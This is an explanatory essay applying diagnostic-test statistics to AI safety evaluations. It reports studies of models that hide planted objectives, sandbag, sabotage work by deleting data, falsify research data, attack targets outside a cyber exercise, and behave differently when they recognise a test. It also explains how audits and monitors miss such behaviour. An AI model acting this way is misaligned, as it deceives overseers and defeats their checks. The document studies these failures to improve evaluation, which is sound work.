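*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a model trained to exploit errors in the system that scores a model's answers during training, and to keep this objective secret. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. The team that failed could only chat with the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from 30% to 95%, and all four teams examined the same model. The result therefore shows that auditors can find such a flaw, but not how often they would.

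People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, avoided this problem by using AI agents as auditors. An agent working alone solved the same game in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had also used the game to develop the agent. A different agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but people had to read many suspicious transcripts to get that result.

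*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and was further trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. The average detection rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, although the groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had trained them.

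These figures measure a kind of sensitivity, with no accompanying figure for specificity. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent may name ten suspected behaviours per run and succeeds if any one of them is right, so an agent that made nine wrong guesses and one right one in every run would get a perfect score.

False alarms were a serious problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The study, led by the UK AI Security Institute, gave auditors five models, two of which performed below their real ability on some tests. The researchers could restore the full performance on demand, which proved that the ability was there. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had caught one of the two and wrongly flagged the other three models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly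 fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

Anthropic's own auditors did much better on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at the company, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. A researcher who normally audits new Claude models received these three and two harmless ones, along with about 2,100 transcripts in which an AI agent had tried to provoke bad behaviour. He correctly identified all five within two hours.

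The agent's own report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but the evidence disappeared when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. An audit's final report can therefore omit a flaw recorded in its notes, so evaluators need to test the whole procedure, including the person or system that writes the report.

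| Study | Models with a flaw | Auditors | Flaw found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | 1 | Four human teams | By 3 of 4 teams | No harmless models |
| Anthropic | The same 1 | AI agents | 13% of attempts; 42% when pooled | No harmless models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 | AI agent | 35.5% of runs; 58.0% with the best tool | No harmless models |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 2 | One human team | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
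| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 | One person with an AI agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

The samples in the last two rows are tiny. Finding three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 44%, and Taylor and colleagues state that ten models (including five from a practice round) and a single team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate. Still, the table shows that an audit's sensitivity depends on the flaw, on whether the model conceals it, and on what the auditors are allowed to do. A developer who reports a clean audit therefore needs evidence of how well that kind of audit detects that kind of flaw.

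### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A virus that a technician adds to a clean liquid may be easier to detect than the same virus in a patient's mucus. Similarly, the flaws that researchers plant in a model for an auditing game may be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident. If so, auditing games will overstate how much an audit can find, which is a form of spectrum bias.

Planted flaws may be easier to detect than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small and readable part of its internal workings, whereas a natural flaw may be more diffuse. But Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a flaw can also make it harder to detect. They studied 80 published models, each trained to follow a hidden rule when making a decision such as whether to buy a car. The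 training had damaged the models' general abilities. Their conversation scored 86% as well as the original model's, and some could no longer explain a decision.

Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 models with a gentler method and the same hidden rules, then ran nine auditing tools on both versions. For one tool, which translates a model's intermediate calculations into words, success improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a second collection, of 19 models, the same tool also did better on models closer to the original. These results are correlations from small models and mainly concern one tool, but they mean that a study of planted flaws may overstate or understate how well an audit works.

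How hard it is to detect a saboteur also depends on the harmless models it is compared with. In the sabotage game, the two harmless models misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic sells, and Treutlein and colleagues write that all three saboteurs would have been trivial to spot next to better-behaved ones. Using harmless models that misbehave made the game a fairer test, much as a diagnostic test is judged more fairly when the people without the disease have similar symptoms than when they are healthy volunteers.

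Planted flaws also differ from natural ones in strength, and evaluators could study this by measuring a limit of detection. To make their models more realistic, Wang and colleagues blend the retrained model with the original in a chosen proportion. A blend with less of the retrained model shows the planted behaviour less. Evaluators could use such blends as a dilution series, weakening a flaw step by step until auditors find it in fewer than 95% of attempts. They could then say how strong a flaw has to be for their audit to be likely to catch it.

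Whether an audit can detect a behaviour depends partly on how many transcripts it covers. In an audit of 2,100 transcripts of one model, a behaviour that appears in one transcript in 700 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once, while one that appears in one in 7,000 has only a 26% chance. These figures are upper limits on the chance of detection, because someone still has to notice the behaviour in the transcript.

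A dilution series cannot measure sensitivity to a flaw that nobody thought to plant. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for known risks defined in advance, and only 34% state which risks they leave out. Open-ended audits sometimes find behaviours that nobody expected. One of Anthropic's agents, for example, found that Claude 4 models tended to drift into what the company called "spiritual bliss". This shows that the agent can find natural behaviours as well as planted ones, but its sensitivity to natural ones is unknown because nobody knows how many it missed.

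### When evaluators do not try hard enough

A doctor who takes a poor throat swab may get a negative result from an infected patient. The equivalent in AI is under-elicitation, where evaluators fail to draw out an ability or behaviour that the model has. They might use poor instructions, give the model too little time, or leave out tools that a real user would have.

AuditBench shows that detecting a problem can depend on the auditor's tools. Some of its models give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The auditing agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the models. When it could use a tool in which a second AI model prepares many varied inputs, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one of these models and 14 of 16 on another. The models were the same in both conditions, so an auditor who had only chatted with them would probably have reported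 a false negative.

The increase was even larger, from 1 run in 16 to 15 in 16, for a model biased against AI regulation. That result is weaker evidence, because Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools partly on that model. Extra tools do not always help, so evaluators have to measure what each one adds. One tool meant to make the models more honest led them to confess to faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

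Refusals are a common reason that evaluations underestimate what a model can do. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI found that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the company's questions on biology and cybersecurity. Scores from such a test mainly measure the safeguards. They may be accurate for a customer who will use the model with those safeguards, but they show little about what the model could do if someone bypassed them.

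OpenAI counts refusals as successes in some of its tests of dangerous abilities, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 15 wrong and refuses 25 scores 85% instead of 60%. OpenAI calls the result a conservative upper bound. This is sensible for a safety decision, although it corrects only for refusals and not for other kinds of weak elicitation. It can also make a new model look more capable than the last one merely because it refuses more often, so developers should publish both scores.

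The amount of reasoning a model does also affects what an evaluation can detect. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI plotted performance against the amount of reasoning the model was allowed, instead of giving a single score. If such a curve is still rising at the highest setting, the evaluation has probably not elicited the model's full capability.

Training can reveal more of a model's ability than instructions can. In the UK game, Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every model that had been holding back. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was an unreliable way to tell which models were underperforming. This hardly matters for many decisions. For example, a developer who needs to know whether a model can help with an attack can use the higher score without establishing why the first one was low.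 The researchers warn that the method may work less well on a model that was not deliberately built to underperform.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require developers to state that their elicitation was adequate, explain why, and submit the explanation to outside experts. It suggests that developers may be able to justify this claim for risks of human misuse, because evaluators can have more access than any attacker, including access to versions of the model without safety training. For risks from a model acting on its own, evaluators need to know the true limit of the model's abilities, and the paper finds no current way to show that evaluators have reached it. A written justification would take little work, but experts could judge it much better if developers also reported how often their evaluation detects the ability in models known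 to have it.

### Models that recognise a test

All the laboratory methods depend on a sample behaving the same in the laboratory as anywhere else. Language models may behave differently when tested, and developers now regularly report signs that their models recognise evaluations.

The most direct sign that a model suspects it is being tested is a remark saying so in its written reasoning. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6%. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished evaluations from real use. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 did not always put this awareness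 into words, so the rates in written reasoning are probably minimum estimates.

How much this distorts a result depends on how the model behaves when it suspects a test. A model might misbehave in 2% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 41% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 1.2%, which is too low but still a useful warning. If it recognises 95%, they will measure 0.1%. The error could be worse if the model mainly recognises the tests that would otherwise be most likely to make it misbehave.

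One of Apollo's results shows how hard it is to judge whether a model is honest or has merely recognised a test. In a simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. If Astra were no more honest than Sol and merely behaved well whenever it recognised a test, it would have had to recognise more than 99% of these runs as tests. It voiced suspicion far less often than that across Apollo's tests, so some of the improvement is probably real. But Apollo concluded that, given Astra's awareness of being tested and a testing period of only three days, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

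Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, where it attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the result would overstate the danger. But the institute noted earlier incidents in which other companies' models wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before doing something they should not have.

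Developers have drawn different conclusions from such findings. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model recognised the scenarios as tests so often that the company did not trust its behaviour in them (quoted in Willison, 2025). This resembles a laboratory discarding a run after a failed control, although the FDA's advice on equivocal results would favour publishing the figures along with the rate of awareness. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged that awareness had so far affected behaviour only modestly. OpenAI writes that tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded can be treated much like tests whose questions leaked into training. It also wrote that it "would likely be unable to catch" deliberate underperformance by Astra, as the news site Transformer reported.

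More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, and their realism can be measured. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks with Astra, it showed an AI grader the original and the replay and asked which was real. The grader chose the replay 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. A grader that always identified the replay would be a clear warning that the tested model might also recognize the simulation, but a grader's failure to do so does not prove that the tested model failed too.

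A model's awareness that it is being tested also limits what auditing games can establish. If evaluators measure an audit's sensitivity on models that have planted flaws but do not recognise tests, the figure may be too high for a newer model that does. Treutlein and colleagues list this among the limits of their own success and propose training saboteurs that can recognise an audit. When a virus mutates, makers of virus tests have to check that their test still detects the new variant. AI evaluators could likewise plant flaws in each new generation of models and run the auditing games again before relying on a clean result.

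## How error rates bear on a decision: sample size, base rates and thresholds

An evaluation that is good at detecting a problem can still miss it by covering too few cases. Surgeons had this difficulty in the 1990s, when many took up keyhole surgery and some reported series of operations without a single death or complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that a complication nobody has seen yet may still happen. The researchers recommended a rule that the statistician James Hanley had published in 1983 for calculating how common such a complication could be.

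### The rule of three

If no errors occur in n independent cases, the upper 95% limit for the true error rate is about 3/n. After 300 operations without a death, for example, the true death rate could still be as high as 1%.

The rule is easy to derive. If the true error rate is p, each case has a chance of 1 − p of being free of errors, and n independent cases have a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of all being free of errors. The upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

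(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for more than 30 cases.

A developer who wants to claim fewer than 1 error in 100,000, as Pieces Technologies did for severe hallucinations, needs about 300,000 error-free cases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact number as 299,572. A single error in the sample raises the requirement to about 474,000 cases, and two errors raise it to about 630,000.

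Safety benchmarks are much smaller than this. Kaur examined eight widely used sets of test prompts, each containing 250 to 2,100. A model that produces no harmful output on the largest set could still do so on as many as one in about 700 similar prompts. For AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 prompts, the rate could be as high as one in 174. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of this size are informative about harms that occur in around 1% of cases, but are several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

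Some harms that developers track are rare. OpenAI estimated from its replayed conversations that about 8.6 in 100,000 replies by GPT-5.6 Sol would be graded as violating its harassment policy. An evaluator who drew 520 replies at random would find no such violation about 96% of the time.

Comparing two models takes more cases than setting a limit for one. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. None of the eight benchmarks is that large, so if a developer reports such an improvement on one of them, it may be due to chance.

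### When 300,000 cases are not enough

The rule of three assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 80%, a clean record limits the rate of errors they would notice to 3/n and the rate of all errors to 3/(0.8n). The developer then needs 375,000 cases instead of 300,000. This simple case of the correction for grader error assumes that reviewers are equally likely to miss any error.

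False alarms from an AI grader add review work. A grader with a specificity of 99.9% would flag about 300 correct answers in a sample of 300,000, and people would have to check each of these before the developer could claim a clean record.

The cases must also be independent, and benchmark prompts often are not, because their writers produce many variations on the same template. A model that handles one variation well will probably handle the others well too, so each extra variation adds less information than a new case would. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by the design effect,

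design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. With groups of 10 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the developer needs roughly 570,000 error-free cases. With groups of 25, it is 3.4, and the requirement exceeds a million. Kaur describes this as an approximation and recommends a model of the correlation itself for the final interval.

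Repeated answers to the same prompt also form a group. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in total, and reported that 4 prompts produced harmful answers. The 95% interval for the share of prompts that produce a harmful answer runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of answers that are harmful matters more directly to users, but it can't be calculated because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. The number could have been anywhere from 4 to 20.

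Researchers are looking for ways to measure rare failures with fewer cases. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), named for a reliability of 99.999%, builds on the observation that language models' failures follow systematic patterns. An evaluator can therefore test mostly the kinds of question where failures are likely, then correct for having oversampled them. The study tested this with three small models on templates for school mathematics problems.

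*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes failures more frequent and then estimates the original rate, using 1,024 labelled runs. On a benchmark of computer code, its most accurate version still missed the true rate for the rarest failures. Some other estimates were far too low because the amplified runs did not include the kinds of failure that occurred in normal use. Such methods can make measuring a known type of failure much less work, but developers who rely on them must assume that unknown failures resemble the known ones.

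### Five out of five

Small samples make it just as hard to estimate how often a monitor catches bad behaviour. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI tested whether another AI model could detect misbehaviour by reading only the tested model's written reasoning. One kind of misbehaviour was promising to keep working after the conversation ended, with no means of doing so. The monitor's score was lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. But Sol rarely made such promises, so each of Sol's scores included only 2 to 5 positive cases, and OpenAI called the apparent decline "highly uncertain".

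Even a perfect result would have shown little with so few cases. A monitor with a true sensitivity of 48% would still catch 5 out of 5 about 2.5% of the time (0.48⁵ ≈ 0.025), so the 95% interval for a monitor that catches 5 out of 5 runs from about 48% to 100%. For 2 out of 2, the interval starts at 16%. These are exact (Clopper-Pearson) intervals, which the FDA mentions as an alternative to the score method and which are safer for very small samples. To show that sensitivity is at least 90%, the monitor would have to catch 36 out of 36.

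The EQUATOR Network's *Estimates of accuracy*, part of a reporting guideline for diagnostic studies, advises caution with imprecise results because "overoptimism lurks". OpenAI acknowledged that its error bars could be misleadingly small with so few positives, and said it would improve how it reports such results. A developer could also create more positive cases by planting the behaviour, as in an auditing game, provided it reports them separately from natural ones.

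### What a positive result means when the condition is rare

The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are ill, depends on prevalence (how common the condition is) as well as on sensitivity and specificity:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

The top of the fraction is the share of all people who are both ill and flagged, and the bottom is the share who are flagged, whether ill or not. In the FDA's example of 220 people, 23% had the condition. The table shows what would happen if doctors used the same test (sensitivity 86.3%, specificity 99.4%) on 100,000 people in populations where the condition is rarer.

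| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% (as in the study) | 20,000 | 455 | 98% |
| 10% | 8,627 | 533 | 94% |
| 1% | 863 | 586 | 60% |
| 0.1% | 86 | 591 | 13% |

As prevalence falls, the number of true positives falls with it, but the number of false positives hardly changes because most people are healthy in every row. At the lowest prevalence, false positives outnumber true positives by almost seven to one.

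When a condition is rare, a small error in specificity also changes the predictive value of a positive result a lot. In the FDA's example, the 95% interval for specificity ran from 96.7% to 99.9%. At a prevalence of 1%, those limits correspond to predictive values of about 21% and 90%, and a doctor would treat a positive result very differently in the two cases.

The FDA's *Medical Devices; Immunology and Microbiology Devices; Classification of the Simple Point-of-Care Device* (2026), an order on rapid COVID-19 tests for use near the patient, requires the label to state that false positives are more likely when few people in the community have respiratory infections.

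Harmful conversations with AI systems are usually much rarer than illness among people who take a medical test. Suppose a safety monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% screens a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 90 of the harmful conversations. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags, or 0.9%, are correct.

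To make half of its flags correct without missing more harmful conversations, the developer would have to raise specificity to about 99.991%. Alternatively, it could send every flag to a second monitor. If that monitor were equally accurate and made its errors independently, it would pass on 81 harmful conversations and about 100 harmless ones, so 45% of the remaining flags would be correct. The number of harmful conversations missed would rise from 10 to 19. In practice, the two monitors may well wrongly flag the same harmless conversations, such as a novelist's questions about poison, which would make the improvement smaller.

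Low prevalence affects published rates too, and OpenAI cautions that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. Even a grader with a specificity of 99.99% would wrongly flag about 10 of every 100,000 harmless replies, more than the 8.6 per 100,000 that OpenAI estimated for harassment.

### Choosing a threshold

A monitor whose flags are wrong 99% of the time may still be worth using, depending on what happens after a flag. If a person spends five minutes reading each flagged conversation, the 9,999 false alarms take about 830 hours to review. If the company instead suspends every flagged user automatically, thousands of innocent people lose their accounts.

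Many monitors and diagnostic tests produce a score, and their developers choose the score at which to raise an alarm. Lowering this cut-off catches more harmful cases but adds false alarms. The best choice depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The invented figures below are for a million conversations, 100 of them harmful. The last three columns show the weighted total of all errors, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 100, 1,000 or 10,000.

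| Cut-off | Caught | False alarms | Miss costs 100 | Miss costs 1,000 | Miss costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 500 | **4,500** | 40,500 | 400,500 |
| Middle | 90 | 9,999 | 10,999 | **19,999** | 109,999 |
| Low | 99 | 50,000 | 50,100 | 51,000 | **60,000** |

Each cut-off is the cheapest for one of the three costs, so nobody can say which is best from sensitivity and specificity alone.

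The same reasoning gives a rule for a single case. If P is the probability that a conversation is harmful, ignoring it has an expected cost of P × (cost of a miss), and acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − P) × (cost of a false alarm). Acting is cheaper when

P > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If missing a harmful conversation is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary review, a person should review any conversation with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The company might consider a wrongful suspension as bad as a miss, in which case the threshold for suspending a user would be 50%. A flag that is right 0.9% of the time would therefore justify a review but not a suspension.

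The rule applies to the flags added by lowering the cut-off, not to the average flag. Moving from the high cut-off to the middle one adds 30 correct flags and 9,499 false ones, so about 0.3% of the added flags are correct. This is above the 0.1% threshold, so the change is worthwhile if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false flag. Moving from the middle cut-off to the low one adds 9 correct flags and about 40,000 false ones. Only about 0.02% of those are correct, so that change is not worthwhile.

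The harms from false negatives and false positives can be hard to compare because they often differ in kind. In 2017, the FDA set minimum performance requirements for rapid flu tests. The order in the Federal Register (2017) includes public comments on what happens when these tests are wrong. A patient with a false negative may go without antiviral drugs and receive antibiotics that do not help, while a patient with a false positive may take antiviral drugs unnecessarily. The two errors may also harm different people. An AI developer loses revenue when it delays a safe model, but the public bears much of the harm if the developer releases a dangerous one. The developer may therefore choose a different threshold from the one the public would want.

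### From acceptable risk to required accuracy

A regulator can also use the rule in reverse, starting with an acceptable risk and working out how accurate a test has to be. The FDA's free software tool *DxGoals* (2025) does this calculation. One of its examples is a blood test for ovarian cancer that could lead to surgery. Researchers had proposed accepting ten operations for every cancer found, which means acting when the probability of cancer is at least 10%. Under the same rule, this treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation.

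The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by the positive likelihood ratio, which *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output* (Biswas, 2016) defines as sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). About 0.159% of women aged 40 to 64 develop ovarian cancer each year, so the odds before the test are about 1 to 628. To raise the probability to 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, a positive result must multiply the odds by 628/9, or about 70. A test with a specificity of 99% would need a sensitivity of at least 70% to do this. With a specificity of 98%, no sensitivity is high enough, because even 100% gives a ratio of only 50.

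A test for ruling something out needs instead to leave a low risk after a negative result. In another of the tool's examples, 5.1% of patients whose records list a penicillin allergy would react to amoxicillin, a related drug, and doctors accept a risk of 0.5% after a negative skin test. A test with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 54% would meet that limit, even though it would wrongly flag almost half of the patients who are not allergic.

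Kaur applies the cost rule to the release of an AI model. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The evidence must then reduce the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 100. Kaur defines a safe model as one with half the harm rate of an unsafe model. If the unsafe model's rate is 1%, no harmful responses to 915 independent prompts is enough evidence. If it is 0.01%, the regulator needs 92,097 prompts.

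The answer depends heavily on the regulator's initial belief. Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 100 that the model is unsafe would need no test results to approve it. Developers and regulators may disagree about those odds far more than about the results, so Kaur recommends publishing both the assumed odds and the assumed costs.

### Performance goals

A manufacturer that sees its results before choosing a threshold can pick one that its test already meets. In its 2013 guidance on pivotal studies (the main studies that support an application to sell a device), the FDA says investigators should specify all primary and secondary outcomes when they design the study. For some tests, the agency also sets a performance goal, a threshold fixed in advance that the confidence limit of the result must meet.

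The order on rapid COVID-19 tests contains such a goal. The manufacturer must compare its test with a molecular method that the FDA accepts, in a multi-site study with a predefined analysis plan. The lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for positive percent agreement must be at least 80%, or at least 70% if the manufacturer adds further safeguards, such as instructions to repeat the test.

Because the goal applies to the lower confidence limit, a small study can fail where a larger one with the same percentage would pass. By the score method, 44 out of 51 (86.3%) has a lower limit of 74.3% and fails the 80% goal, while 138 out of 160 (also 86.3%) has a lower limit of 80.1% and passes.

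The goal also protects patients from weak tests that pass by luck. With 100 infected people, a test needs at least 88 positive results to pass. A test with a true agreement of exactly 80% would pass only about 2.5% of the time, while one with a true agreement of 90% would pass about 80% of the time. A manufacturer with a good test can improve its chances by recruiting more infected people.

OpenAI compares its models' scores on tests of dangerous abilities with what it calls "indicative thresholds". In the GPT-5.6 card, these thresholds are often based on how human experts scored. One test has 108 questions about errors in laboratory protocols, and its threshold is 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5%, which OpenAI reported as below the threshold.

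When a developer claims that a model lacks an ability, the upper confidence limit is the one that matters, because the danger is that the model is more capable than it appears. If Sol answered 47 of the 108 questions correctly, the upper limit is 52.9%, just below the threshold. With two more correct answers, the upper limit would have been 54.8%, and OpenAI could not have ruled out expert-level ability. The threshold is also uncertain, since OpenAI based it on only 19 scientists. This test did not decide the outcome, because Sol exceeded the thresholds on three other tests and OpenAI applied its "High" biological safeguards anyway. But a developer that relied on a result this close would need to state in advance which confidence limit it would use.

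### Whether accuracy improves outcomes

A test can meet a demanding performance goal without helping anyone, because a result benefits a patient only if it changes what a doctor or patient does and that change leads to a better outcome. For studies of outcomes, the FDA asks in its 2013 guidance for evidence of benefit to patients rather than evidence of how the device functions. But most pivotal studies of diagnostic tests measure performance, according to a summary of the guidance by RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy. According to *Is this test fit-for-purpose?* (2025), where approval depends on performance evidence, current US and European rules require that evidence to make it possible to assess whether the test will achieve its intended benefit.

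Ovarian cancer screening shows that an accurate test can have little benefit. The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening randomly assigned about 200,000 women aged 50 to 74 to annual screening or no screening. One screening group had blood tests, followed by ultrasound scans if the results were worrying. In 2015, Menon and colleagues reported that this approach had a sensitivity of about 86% and a specificity of 99.8%. It led to about five operations for each invasive cancer found, half as many as in the FDA's example.

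The screened group also had 39% more cancers diagnosed at an early stage than the unscreened group. But Menon and colleagues reported in the *Lancet* in 2021 that, after a median follow-up of 16 years, about 0.6% of women in each group had died of the disease. Finding these cancers earlier had not saved a detectable number of lives. A study that measured only sensitivity, specificity and stage at diagnosis would have supported a screening programme that exposed healthy women to surgery for little or no benefit.

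With AI systems, the benefit can disappear even earlier, when a person tries to use the answer. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK doctor-written descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

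The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. Participants who used the models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and were no better than the control group at naming conditions or choosing what to do. Some users left out important symptoms, and others did not adopt the model's correct suggestion. A benchmark of complete, well-written questions cannot measure these failures, which arose in the conversation.

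The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now obsolete, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also acting out scenarios, so the study measured their decisions rather than their health. A hospital or health service that wants to offer a newer model to the public could repeat the experiment on its own patients with that model. It would need a control group, because the model's accuracy does not show whether people make better decisions with it than without it.

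## How studies are reported and appraised

A buyer who reads that a test has a sensitivity of 90% also needs to know which patients the investigators left out, what they did with unclear results and how they determined who was ill. Published studies often omitted this information. In response, a group of researchers and journal editors issued the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) in 2003, a checklist of 25 items that appeared in two dozen journals. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) revised the checklist and expanded it to 30 items.

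The items follow the order of a scientific paper. Authors describe the new test and the reference standard in enough detail for someone else to repeat the study. They state whether they took patients consecutively, at random or by convenience, and whether the people who applied the reference standard knew the new test's results. They report how severe the disease was in those who had it, and which other illnesses the rest had. They also give the two-by-two table and confidence intervals for the estimates.

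Several items added in 2015 make it harder to reinterpret a study after the results are in. Authors now state their hypothesis, their planned sample size, and where they registered the study. Registration means entering a study in a public register, ideally before it begins, so that others can learn of it even if the results are never published. AI evaluators occasionally do the same, as OpenAI did with its forecasts for GPT-5.4.

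### The flow diagram

Bossuyt and colleagues also expect every report to include a diagram of how participants moved through the study. Suppose researchers report that 90 of 100 people with a condition tested positive, a sensitivity of 90%. The table below contains the numbers their diagram would show.

| Stage | People | Lost before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 500 | 40 declined to take part |
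| Took the new test | 460 | 20 had unclear results |
| Had a clear result (110 positive, 330 negative) | 440 | 180 who tested negative never had the reference standard |
| Counted in the two-by-two table | 260 | |

The reference standard found the condition in 90 of the 110 people who tested positive, and in 10 of the 150 who tested negative and were checked. If the condition is equally common among the 180 people who tested negative but were not checked, the test missed another 12 cases, and its sensitivity is 90/112, or 80%. A reader who had only the two-by-two table could not detect this verification bias, because the table includes only the 260 people who were checked.

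AI evaluations also lose cases when software crashes halfway through a task, models refuse or run out of time, or evaluators discard faulty questions, as Ansari and colleagues did in their physics audit. A diagram showing how many cases were lost for each reason would take up half a page of a system card.

### What STARD-AI adds

The STARD group wrote its 2015 checklist for all kinds of medical test, but the checklist has no items on matters specific to AI, such as training data. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, September 2025) adds them. More than 240 people voted in the rounds that shaped the new list. Sounderajah and colleagues count 18 new or modified items, and a line-by-line comparison with the 2015 list suggests that 14 are new and 4 are reworded.

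Under the new items, authors report:

- who labelled the data, and how experienced those people were;
- how they trained and tested the system, with the sample size at each stage;
- who should use the system, and how much expertise users need;
- whether the condition is distributed in the data as it would be in the intended use population;
- how any outside dataset differs from the data they used for development;
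- whether they store the system's outputs so that others can audit them.

Most of these would suit a language model with little change. The first could cover AI graders as well as people. OpenAI in effect met the fourth when it said that its user-flagged conversations do not represent ordinary traffic. The last is harder because stored outputs may contain private conversations or instructions for an attack. A developer might have to show them only to auditors it trusts.

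A few of the older items need adapting for language models. For example, diagnostic researchers report the time between the new test and the reference standard, since a patient can recover or get worse in between. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is the age of the answer key, because the right answer to a question like "Who is the prime minister?" can change.

### QUADAS-3 and the ideal trial

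Authors can report every item on the STARD checklist and still have done a badly biased study. For example, they might report that they compared severe cases with healthy volunteers. According to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting checklist*, reporting guidelines "do not prescribe how research should be designed or conducted". Reviewers who collect all the studies of a test must judge the bias and decide how far to trust each one.

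Many reviewers use a tool called QUADAS. Its second version, from 2011, had more than 12,000 citations when Whiting and colleagues (2025) presented a draft of the third at a conference. *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), the final version, came out in February 2026 and divides the assessment into six phases. The University of Bristol, which hosts the tool, explains how often reviewers carry out each phase.

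| Phase | What reviewers do | How often |
|---|---|---|
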